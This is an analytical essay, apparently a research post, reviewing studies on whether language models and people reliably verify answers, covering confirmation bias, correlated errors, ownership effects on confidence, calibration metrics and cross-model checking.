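The model then wrote out its reasoning and answered again. The main case was Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. When its belief was strong, the model wrote shorter reasoning, said more in favour of one option and gave fewer reasons against the others. The reasoning also led back to the original answer more often, including when that answer was confidently wrong. Overall, reasoning slightly lowered Mistral's accuracy, from 71% to 69%. OLMo2-7B, whose beliefs were weaker, improved from 62% to 77%.

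Strong beliefs also made models resist another model's arguments. OLMo2-7B received reasoning that Mistral had written in support of a different answer from the one OLMo2 preferred. OLMo2 adopted the new answer 78% of the time when its own belief was weak, but only 50% when it was strong.

Most of this evidence is correlational. It may also sometimes be reasonable for a model to keep its answer, because its confident answers are right more often than its doubtful ones and Mistral's reasoning could be wrong. But a checker that already favors Sydney can argue for Sydney whether or not the prompt mentions it. If the checker favors the same answer as the solver, as it will when they are the same model, its written reasoning protects against errors less than it appears to.

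### The VeriMap audit

The fullest test of the second explanation is VeriMap, an audit by Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Verification Mirage*. It used questions about medical images, such as whether a scan shows a certain finding or which side of the body the finding is on. The checkers were six open vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters each. The questions came from five datasets, giving 30 combinations of model and dataset.

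Each model answered the questions, then ran a confirming check on its own answers in a new conversation that included the image. A separate language model labeled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. A human expert agreed with its labels on 98 of 100 sampled cases.

On average, the checkers approved 71.0% of wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were mistaken. The published averages give a likelihood ratio of about 1.15, so an approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Medical images seem to be especially hard to check. In a smaller comparison with five of the models, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones.

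In 27 of the 30 combinations, the false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. This shows that the checkers leaned toward approval, but not why. For example, a checker that ignored the image and approved three quarters of answers at random would have a false acceptance rate of 75% and a false rejection rate of 25%.

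#### Do checkers favour their own mistakes?

To separate leniency from shared mistakes, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had all six check each one without being told which model had written it. This gave 122,364 verdicts, and every approval among them was a false acceptance.

A high approval rate for a model's own errors could still have an innocent cause. The checker may approve nearly everything, or the solver's errors may be unusually plausible to everyone. The researchers therefore fitted a regression with a separate term for each of these. In simplified form, for checker $c$, solver $s$ and dataset $d$:

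$$\log \frac{P(\text{approve})}{P(\text{reject})} = \alpha_c + \beta_s + \gamma_d + \delta_c \cdot [\,s = c\,]$$

Here $\alpha_c$ is the checker's general leniency, $\beta_s$ is how acceptable the solver's errors are to checkers in general, and $\gamma_d$ adjusts for the dataset. The bracket is 1 when the checker and the solver are the same model and 0 otherwise. The full version also adjusts for differences between individual questions and answers. The remaining term, $\delta_c$, is own-error dependence, and $e^{\delta_c}$ expresses it as an odds ratio.

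| Checker | Own wrong answers approved | Odds ratio for own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.32 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.17 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.38 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.53 |

All six ratios are well above 1. If a checker had a 50% chance of approving another model's comparable error, an odds ratio of 2.32 would give it a 70% chance of approving its own, and a ratio of 8.53 would give it a 90% chance.

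A rival explanation is that models favour their own answers, right or wrong. In a further test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the checkers did favour their own in both groups, by an average of about 10 percentage points for correct answers and 18 for wrong ones. The difference of 7 points is statistically significant overall, but most of it comes from three of the six models, and Gemma-4-E4B contributes by far the most.

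Jin and colleagues conclude that general self-preference can't fully account for the effect, which seems right. But I would not read the 10 points as evidence against shared mistakes either. -

A checker that privately works out its own answer and compares the two would also favour its own correct answers, because it would reach them again. Jin and colleagues don't settle on a mechanism, but they mention shared blind spots and a familiar style of answering as possible explanations.

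Different models' errors are also correlated, though less strongly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

#### Replacing the image

Perhaps the checkers make little use of the image. Jin and colleagues tested this by replacing each image with the most similar other image in the same dataset, usually one from the same type of question, and repeating the check. An approval that depends on what the image shows should often disappear after the swap.

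Most approvals survived the swap, at similar rates whether they were right or wrong. In the main text, 66.4% of false acceptances and 70.4% of true acceptances persisted. In the appendix, which counts 2,273 approvals, the figures are 74.3% and 79.6%. This doesn't prove that the checkers ignored the images, because a similar scan may show the same finding. But it is consistent with a checker that judges largely by whether the answer sounds plausible for the question. Such a checker would tend to accept wrong answers from a solver that also relies on plausibility.

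Marking the relevant region of the image for the checkers didn't reliably help. Approvals fell by 7.6 points for wrong answers and 6.4 points for correct ones, so the checkers became slightly stricter but not clearly better at telling the two apart.

In another test, five of the checkers judged where a marked structure lay in an image, for example in the left or right half. Their verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the prompt included the coordinate needed to answer, and 44% when it included a true but irrelevant coordinate. The missing fact therefore explained some of the errors, but these models often failed even when they had it.

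#### Hiding the answer

Only the last test distinguishes between the two explanations. Jin and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the same model answer them again without seeing its first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. By a stricter count in the appendix, which covers 1,503 wrong answers, 75.7% of the new attempts repeated the error, 16.0% ended in a different error or no clear answer, and only 8.3% were correct.

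How often a model repeats an answer depends partly on how much randomness its sampling allows. Without randomness, the same model should give the same answer to the same prompt, so a high repeat rate isn't surprising in itself. It does show that the model makes these errors without being prompted to, and that checking again with the same model seldom removes them.

Blind re-solving caught even fewer errors than the ordinary check. It accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary check accepted 68% to 76%. If seeing the answer were the main reason checkers accept wrong ones, hiding it should have lowered these rates. Apparently, a model asked to judge an answer sometimes rejects one that it would give again if it re-solved the problem.

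Combining the two checks gives a rough idea of how much the pull of seeing an answer could contribute to false acceptances. On PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, the researchers kept an approval only if the model also reached a compatible answer without seeing the proposed one. The false acceptance rate fell from 72.5% to 64.9%. So about nine in ten false acceptances were of answers the model would have given anyway, and at most one in ten depended on seeing the answer.

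In that remaining group, the shown answer can matter a lot. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which Phi-4-Multimodal had approved an answer but gave a different one when it answered blind. They then showed it the blind answer as the proposal. The model approved both answers in 187 cases, or 73%. Among 68 pairs of plain yes/no opposites, it approved both in 63. It did this despite having the lowest false acceptance rate of the six models. Either the shown answer swayed it or its standard for approval was very low, and this test doesn't show which.

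### Is "confirmation bias" the right name?

The name fits the rule-discovery game, where models mostly look for evidence that agrees with their guess. It also fits much of what Wan and colleagues found, since a prior belief shaped the reasoning meant to test it.

Confirmation bias explains less well why a model sticks with an answer it can see. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, agreeing advice moved its confidence about 1.1 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, and disagreeing advice about 2.6 times as much. That is closer to the opposite of confirmation bias. They call the tendency to stick with a visible answer a choice-supportive bias, which means standing by a choice because one has made it. They could not properly test agreeing advice with the answer visible, because the model's confidence was already close to its maximum.

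"Confirmation bias" is a misleading name for shared mistakes. A model that misreads a scan the same way twice, without seeing a proposed answer, hasn't favoured any evidence. "Correlated error" describes this better and suggests a different remedy. Hiding the answer may help when seeing it would sway the checker, but a repeated misreading calls for a checker with different weaknesses or a test that targets the disputed detail, which is the idea behind MirageCheck, the repair that Jin and colleagues propose.

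Both explanations have support, but in different settings. The pull toward a proposed answer is well established when a model sees its own earlier answer in the same conversation. There is less evidence for it when the check runs in a fresh conversation, as it usually does. In that setting, shared mistakes explain most of the false acceptances in the VeriMap audit. The audit covered only small models and medical images, so the proportion may differ for frontier models or text questions.

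## Does the check make confidence more accurate, or only higher?

A checker that approves most wrong answers can still be useful if it approves them with lower confidence than right ones. The VeriMap audit counted yes/no verdicts, so it can't show whether this happens. Other researchers have measured confidence in verdicts, for both language models and people.

### The same answer, from the model or from a user

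A chat model receives a conversation as one text, in which markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies. A developer can therefore place an answer in the model's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this placement changes a model's confidence, using six open-weight chat models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion), and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). The questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects.

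For each question, the researchers presented all four options one at a time, once as the model's answer and once as a user's, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They used three methods: P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice of seven phrases, which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 ("very low") to 1 ("very high").

The table shows how much higher each measure was, averaged over the six models, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

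| Method | Rise in confidence | Rise in calibration error | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| Percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.195 |
| Phrase | 0.268 | 0.261 | 0.252 |

The answers were identical, so the placement gave the models no new evidence about whether the answers were correct. Calibration error rose in all 18 combinations of model and method, though three of the increases were too small to rule out chance. With the phrase method, the error rose by 0.436 for Qwen3-30B but only 0.025 for the larger Llama model.

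Calibration error also rose on other tasks. On GSM8K, the average rise was between 0.080 and 0.142 depending on the method, though Qwen3-30B and the larger Gemma showed almost no rise. On a version of MMLU without listed options, the average rise was between 0.063 and 0.181. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, the error rose by 0.077 to 0.113 on the original MMLU questions.

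The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's. This is the opposite of what we would expect from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users that chat models have a reputation for. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is good. However, the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of placement, because the wording of the prompts also differed. The percentage and phrase prompts asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the model's turn, and about "the answer" otherwise.

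Kumaran and colleagues provide independent support. They found that Gemma 3 12B became about 0.21 more confident when it could see its first answer. With no advice, the model had no new information, so they took its initial confidence as the correct level. When they also hid the first answer, its confidence was on average within 0.001 of that level. By that standard, the whole rise was overconfidence. The model was also reluctant to change a visible answer about invented cities, even though the prompt gave all their latitudes. The effect therefore can't be explained only by a visible answer outweighing facts that the model has to recall.

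### What does the remedy fix?

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose copying the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. This needs no training and no access to the model's internals. The table compares average calibration errors on MMLU with those of the base models, which are the same models before they were trained to be chat assistants.

| Method | Base model | Chat model, own answer | Chat model, user's answer |
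|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

With P(True), the remedy removes about half of the calibration gap between the chat models and the base models. With percentages, it removes most of the gap, and with phrases, the chat models become better calibrated than the base models.

The remaining errors are large. Someone who knew nothing about the subjects could give every option a confidence of 25%, which would produce a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. With the remedy, the models' average Brier scores were 0.208 with P(True), 0.352 with percentages and 0.181 with phrases, so only the phrases beat the uninformed guess, and only slightly. The confidences were also inconsistent. Exactly one option is correct, so the confidences in the four options should add up to 100%, but they added up to between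 135% and 243% when the options appeared as a user's answers, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

A check in a fresh conversation usually has the proposed answer in the user's message already, so the remedy of moving it there changes nothing. Ownership bias matters more when someone asks "Are you sure?" in the same chat, or when a developer adds a confidence question to the end of an existing conversation.

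The experiment also differs from a confirming check because three quarters of its answers were wrong by design, while a confirming check is given only top answers, most of which may be right. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. That is 45 points too high across all four options, since only one is right, but it is correct for the top answers of a solver with 70% accuracy. So there is good evidence that ownership raises confidence, but how much this harms the calibration of top answers depends on how high the confidence was before. Calibration also got worse on the open-ended questions, which are closer to normal use.

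Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it's unclear whether the remedy helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They saw no clear difference in how confidence shifted for correct and incorrect answers, which suggests that the remedy mostly lowers confidence in both.

### Better ranking with worse percentages

Phalod measured ranking and calibration together, using the ordinary confirming check. Each of the five small models chose the option with the highest length-adjusted probability, then judged whether that answer was true or false. The questions came from ARC-Challenge and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions.

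Each pair of numbers in the table shows the result for the option probability first and the check second. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for calibration error and the Brier score.

| Test and model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Phi-2 | 53% | 0.547 → 0.759 | 0.134 → 0.064 | 0.269 → 0.204 |
| ARC, Qwen-1.5B | 49% | 0.557 → 0.765 | 0.119 → 0.272 | 0.272 → 0.287 |
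| ARC, Qwen-7B | 60% | 0.555 → 0.886 | 0.166 → 0.239 | 0.268 → 0.238 |
| ARC, TinyLlama-1.1B | 28% | 0.484 → 0.525 | 0.080 → 0.538 | 0.221 → 0.492 |
| ARC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 28% | 0.511 → 0.463 | 0.383 → 0.339 | 0.427 → 0.370 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 47% | 0.590 → 0.608 | 0.109 → 0.073 | 0.255 → 0.242 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B | 44% | 0.611 → 0.548 | 0.075 → 0.307 | 0.244 → 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B | 53% | 0.593 → 0.667 | 0.123 → 0.351 | 0.260 → 0.363 |
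| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B | 27% | 0.562 → 0.363 | 0.040 → 0.591 | 0.194 → 0.552 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 40% | 0.614 → 0.494 | 0.399 → 0.340 | 0.419 → 0.392 |

The best result is for Qwen-7B on ARC. Its option probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones little better than chance. After the check, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 89% of the time, but calibration error also rose. Ranking improved and calibration worsened in three other rows too, although TinyLlama's gain in ranking on ARC is small enough to be due to chance.

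Phi-2 improved on both measures, clearly on ARC and slightly on TruthfulQA. The DeepSeek model's calibration error fell but its ranking got worse, the reverse of Qwen-7B. A developer who measures only one property can't infer the other.

TinyLlama on TruthfulQA is the worst case. Its AUROC of 0.363 means that wrong answers usually received more confidence than right ones, so abstaining on the least confident answers would remove fewer wrong answers than abstaining at random. The model was right on 27% of the questions, and at that accuracy a calibration error of 0.591 must come mostly from overconfidence. If all of it did, the average confidence was about 86%. For the Qwen models, the published figures aren't enough to tell whether the check made confidence too high or too low.

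#### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score of Qwen-7B on ARC improved even though its calibration error got worse. This is possible because the score rewards both properties. If confidences are grouped into bins, it is approximately

$$\text{Brier} \approx \underbrace{\sum_b w_b\,(c_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b w_b\,(a_b-a)^2}_{\text{separation}} + a(1-a)$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of answers in bin $b$, $c_b$ their average confidence, $a_b$ their accuracy, and $a$ the accuracy over all answers. The separation term is large when some bins contain mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones. The last term, $a(1-a)$, is the score for giving every answer the same confidence $a$.

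For Qwen-7B on ARC, $a$ is 0.602, so a constant confidence of 60% would have a Brier score of 0.240. The check's unadjusted percentages scored 0.238, which is hardly better, because miscalibration cancelled nearly all the benefit of ranking the answers very well. The calibration error of 0.239 implies a miscalibration term of at least $0.239^2 \approx 0.057$, so correcting the percentages would lower the Brier score to roughly 0.18 or less.

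Most of the checks did badly by this standard. Only Phi-2 on both tests and Qwen-7B on ARC scored better than a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. The option probabilities were not much better, beating the constant in only two of the ten rows, and by tiny margins.

#### Can the percentages be corrected?

A common correction is temperature scaling. For a True/False check, it divides the difference between the two raw scores by a constant $\tau$ before converting it to a probability:

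$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{True}}-\ell_{\text{False}})/\tau}}$$

A $\tau$ above 1 pulls every confidence toward 0.5 without changing the order of the answers. Kumaran and colleagues applied this correction to Gemma's option probabilities. They chose $\tau = 3.3$ using 40,000 questions with known answers, which left a calibration error of 0.09.

Dividing the scores by a positive constant, however, can't move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a model is right a quarter of the time but gives nearly every answer a confidence above 0.5, the correction also has to subtract a constant from the scores. A correction that keeps answers in the same order can't repair a check that ranks wrong answers above right ones. Phalod rescaled the option probabilities but not the check's confidence, so the study doesn't show how well the checks would have done if corrected.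 A correction fitted on one set of questions might fail on another, since Qwen-7B's calibration error after the check was 0.239 on ARC and 0.351 on TruthfulQA.

TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model were right on only 28% of the ARC questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so we can learn little from their results about checking a competent solver. The DeepSeek model learned from a model that reasons in writing before it answers, but scoring the options directly gave it no chance to reason first. This may explain why it did so much worse than Qwen-7B, which is about the same size.

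### Is the second call worth it?

The solver's first call provides a confidence without any extra calls, and Phalod found that how it is computed matters a great deal. The option probabilities in the table above correct for the length of each option, and LL-SUM is the same measure without that correction.

LL-SUM had a better area under the risk-coverage curve than the check in eight of the ten combinations of model and test. The check did slightly better in the other two, Qwen-7B and TinyLlama on ARC. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B had an AUROC of 0.742 with LL-SUM and 0.667 with the check. On ARC, the check had a higher AUROC than LL-SUM for Phi-2 and both Qwen models.

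The error rates of Qwen-7B show what this means for a system that abstains:

| Answers kept | Length-adjusted probability | Check | LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, top 80% | 36.9% | 27.1% | 23.5% |
| ARC, top 50% | 36.2% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| TruthfulQA, top 80% | 44.4% | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| TruthfulQA, top 50% | 39.2% | 35.1% | 25.7% |

On ARC, the check gives a lower error rate than LL-SUM when the system answers half the questions, but a higher one when it answers 80%. Part of the reason is that LL-SUM sometimes picks a different top answer. The length-adjusted method was wrong on 39.8% of the ARC questions. Even if the 20% of answers it withheld were all wrong, its error rate on the rest would be 24.8%. LL-SUM's error rate when answering 80% was 23.5%, so it must have chosen more right answers to begin with.

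This complicates the comparison, because Phalod ran the check only on the length-adjusted answers. We can't tell from these data how much a check would add to LL-SUM's own top answers. Still, anyone who can read the probability of True can usually read the option probabilities too, so it makes sense to try those before making a second call.

The wording of the check can also matter. Phalod tried a second prompt that described the task as an audit. On ARC this changed AUROC by at most 0.026, but for Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA it raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. That check had ranked answers worse than the length-adjusted probability did, and with the audit prompt it ranked them about equally well.

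P(True) compares no more favourably with other low-compute signals on a newer closed model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA and 50 from AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, agreement among repeated samples had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated percentages and 0.19 for P(True). On AIME, where the model's majority answer was rarely right, the correlation for P(True) was only 0.12. With so few questions, the differences between the methods could be chance, but none was reliable enough to use alone for deciding when the model should abstain.

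### People as checkers

Unlike a model checking itself from memory, a person can look for outside evidence. Researchers in scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors, hope that people can use such advantages to catch a model's errors. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it.

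*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed the transcripts from that study and found little sign that questioning the model had produced the gain. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that participants mostly answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy is more accurate than the person or the model alone as long as each can answer questions the other can't, but it stops helping once the model can answer everything the person can.

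The evidence is indirect, because difficult questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more errors. The pattern was also absent on QuALITY, a test about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. They could hardly have known the answers themselves, so the strategy would not have worked there.

Recchia and colleagues then reduced the advantage of prior knowledge by using questions that few people could answer unaided, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 participants each discussed four of these questions with GPT-3.5, which was right on 75% of them. Participants who only talked with the model were right on 69%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

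In the extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants typically gave the model's answer a 53% probability of being right before the conversation. The conversation multiplied the odds by about 4.5 when the model was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Starting from 53%, that gives 84% for right answers and 72% for wrong ones. Participants became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also ended up trusting most of the wrong ones.

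#### Twenty minutes of research per question

The main experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants set a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer with reasoning from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and set the slider again. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they set it a final time.

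GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences, differing in one word, better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 explained that one word meant "cry" and the other "scream". A participant could look up both words, but few questions in law or surgery are so easy to check.

Half of the participants also received six research questions written by GPT-4 to help them test its answer. They averaged 73% accuracy and the other half averaged 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than they would have by accepting GPT-4's answers.

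Participants' research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer. Over the whole task, they multiplied the odds they gave GPT-4's answer by about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. But their confidence in wrong answers rose too, and it rose further during the research meant to test those answers. This also happened among the last 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

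Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answer held the best researchers back, but the result is consistent with that.

#### When is finding no contradiction good evidence?

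Participants' accounts help explain why their confidence rose. Many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing, and took this as support. One who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another reasoned that GPT-4 might be wrong if its answer didn't match the research, then found that it matched.

Failing to find a contradiction is evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one. Let $w$ be the chance that the research turns up a contradiction when the answer is wrong, and $r$ the chance that it seems to turn one up when the answer is right. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of

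$$\frac{1-r}{1-w}$$

Suppose right answers never seem contradicted, so $r$ is zero. If an expert would expose 90% of wrong answers, finding no contradiction multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 10, which raises a probability of 75% to 97%. If a layperson would expose only 20%, finding no contradiction multiplies the odds by 1.25, which raises 75% to 79%.

The participants were probably closer to the layperson in this example. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to judge the research questions that GPT-4 wrote for its 12 wrong answers. The experts thought only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and only 55% of those GPT-4 marked as high priority. Participants could therefore follow the suggestions carefully for 20 minutes without getting close to finding the error.

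Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. The participants' accounts fit that explanation, but a rise alone doesn't prove bias. Someone who finds nothing against an answer should become a little more confident in it, even if the answer is wrong. Whether participants overreacted depends on $w$, which the experiment didn't measure.

The researchers tested only simple forms of help, two-option questions and people without expertise in the subjects. They say the effect may not carry over to expert judges or stronger methods of oversight.

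### When higher confidence is better calibrated

The three experiments differ in how much new information the check could provide. Moving an answer from the user's turn to the model's provides none. Asking a model whether its answer is true can draw on knowledge that the option probabilities didn't reflect, as it evidently did for Qwen-7B on ARC. Online research can provide facts that neither the person nor the model had. New information helps a checker tell right answers from wrong ones, but whether calibration improves also depends on the initial confidence.

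The people who talked with GPT-3.5 began by giving its answers a typical probability of 53%, which was 22 points too low for a model that was right on 75% of the questions. After the conversation they gave 81%, which was about six points too high, so their overall trust in the model was closer to its actual accuracy than before.

In the same experiment, some participants read GPT-3.5's arguments for both options before talking with it. They moved less toward its answer than participants who only talked with it, and did better on the questions it got wrong. But their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. Recchia and colleagues explain that greater confidence in the model helped because the model was usually right, and warn that this might not hold for a less accurate one.

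Even ownership bias could improve calibration in a model that is too cautious. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash gave its answers an average P(True) of 0.78, but 91% of them were correct. Adding the average ownership effect of 0.158 would raise this to 0.94, three points too high instead of 13 points too low. A developer who presented such a model's answers as a user's to reduce overconfidence could make its calibration worse.

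## Is a second model a better checker than the model itself?

A second model can be a better checker because it is stronger than the solver, or because it makes different mistakes. If the advantage comes mainly from strength, the stronger model could simply answer the question itself. Even a model no better than the solver is worth an extra call if the advantage comes mainly from making different mistakes.

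### Checking within and across families

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, on nine benchmarks ranging from sudoku and matrix multiplication to competition mathematics and everyday knowledge. Their main results cover 21 models from the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

Verifier gain, the accuracy of approved answers minus the solver's accuracy, was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Better solvers were more likely to approve their own wrong answers and those of models in the same family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. They also gained no more from self-checking than weaker solvers did.

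Some of this pattern would appear even if models had no bias toward their own work. When a strong model checks its own answers, the only errors to catch are those a strong model makes. When it checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker, and it can catch their mistakes by getting the right answer itself. Verifier gain can also be larger when the solver is often wrong.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions are. They used a text-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, and averaged the similarity over all problems. Among 12 of the smaller models, checkers approved more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. This held for both the 24 pairs from the same family and the 108 pairs from different families. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose for pairs from different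 families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

The researchers conclude that checkers favour solutions like their own. That may be right, but similarity is also correlated with ability. Two accurate models write similar solutions partly because both are usually correct, and the few mistakes an accurate model makes tend to be hard to spot. Comparing pairs of models of equal accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

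### Do reasoning models already check themselves?

Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after reasoning post-training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at working through problems. After the training, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were better at solving problems, and both, especially Qwen3, were better at checking solutions from other model families. But both approved more of their own wrong answers, and self-checking helped them less.

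The improvement across families is easier to interpret than the self-checking result, because the checkers judged nearly the same solvers before and after training. In self-checking, training also changed the solver. The trained model makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are probably harder to catch.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me verify", "wait" and "reconsider". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already checked its answer and kept it will probably approve it again if asked.

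This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the four families differ in many other ways. A better test would be to stop a reasoning model from rechecking while it solves a problem and see whether a separate check becomes more useful.

### Changing only the checker

Agrawal and colleagues compared checkers on the same solutions. Small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma-3-4B) wrote four solutions to each mathematics problem. When the answers disagreed, a checker received one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts. It had to quote the facts each solution relied on, say whether the solution used them correctly, and judge the solution sound or flawed. A fixed rule then picked an answer judged sound, or kept the majority answer if there was none.

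The checker saw rival answers together, so this isn't quite a confirming check. But the researchers ran it twice with the same solutions, prompt and rule, once with the solver as the checker and once with the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The last column shows the change in accuracy compared with the majority vote.

| Benchmark | Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Likelihood ratio | Change in accuracy |
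|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solver | 57.0% | 36.5% | 1.6 | −3.3 points |
| GSM8K | gpt-oss-120b | 86.7% | 1.8% | 47.5 | +5.0 points |
| MATH-500 | Solver | 56.3% | 43.3% | 1.3 | −2.3 points |
| MATH-500 | gpt-oss-120b | 60.8% | 5.2% | 11.8 | +5.9 points |
| JEEBench | Solver | 44.6% | 42.5% | 1.1 | −2.2 points |
| JEEBench | gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | 0.5% | 48.9 | +3.5 points |

On GSM8K, self-checking corrected 18 majority answers but replaced 57 correct ones with wrong ones. When gpt-oss-120b did the checking instead, it corrected 61 and replaced two correct ones with wrong ones. The loss in accuracy from self-checking on JEEBench is small enough to be due to chance, but the other five changes in accuracy are not.

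The JEEBench result also shows the limits of a high likelihood ratio. Approval from gpt-oss-120b was very strong evidence there, but the model approved only a quarter of the correct answers, so the system usually fell back on the vote. The demanding format was not the source of the improvement, since the same model gained more when it could reason freely and simply name the best answer (5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points on the three benchmarks).

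#### Quoting the condition and misreading it

Half the problems were altered versions of existing ones. In many of these, the researchers changed a condition so that the obvious method gave a wrong answer. In one, Sara earns $4 each time she mows the lawn, but only after the first four times. When the solver acted as the checker, it copied this condition word for word and then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

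Another problem shortened the first leg of a relay race to 380 metres but left the running times unchanged. The solver correctly noted that the first runner covered 380 metres in 60 seconds, but then approved a solution that had adjusted the time to fit the shorter distance.

In 83% of 41 self-checks on such problems, the solver discussed the changed condition but still approved a solution that misused it. Asking a checker to quote its evidence directs it to the relevant text, but it can still misinterpret that text.

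#### Strength or independence?

The experiment shows that the choice of checker can turn a loss into a gain. But gpt-oss-120b came from a different family than the solvers, had roughly 10 to 30 times as many parameters, and had been trained to reason, and Agrawal and colleagues say they can't tell which of these differences mattered. They plan to compare checkers of different sizes from a single family.

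gpt-oss-120b had another possible advantage. It had helped to vet the altered problems, so the test included only those it had already solved correctly. However, it also raised accuracy on the original problems, which it had not vetted, by 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

### Why not let the stronger model answer?

Agrawal and colleagues didn't test the most obvious alternative, giving the problems directly to gpt-oss-120b. They acknowledge that this could weaken the practical case for using that model to choose among a weaker model's answers.

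A checker that chooses among existing answers can't pick a correct answer that the solver never produced. On the original problems, at least one of the four samples was correct for 95.7% of GSM8K problems, 70.1% of MATH-500 problems and 41.5% of JEEBench problems. If gpt-oss-120b can solve more problems than that by itself, using it to choose among these samples will always be less accurate than having it solve the problems directly.

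Other results from the same study suggest that on GSM8K, a large model would do better answering directly than checking a small model's answers. Three larger open solvers, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, averaged 96.9% by voting among their own samples. The small solvers reached 93.5% when gpt-oss-120b checked their answers in the structured format, and 94.1% when it judged freely.

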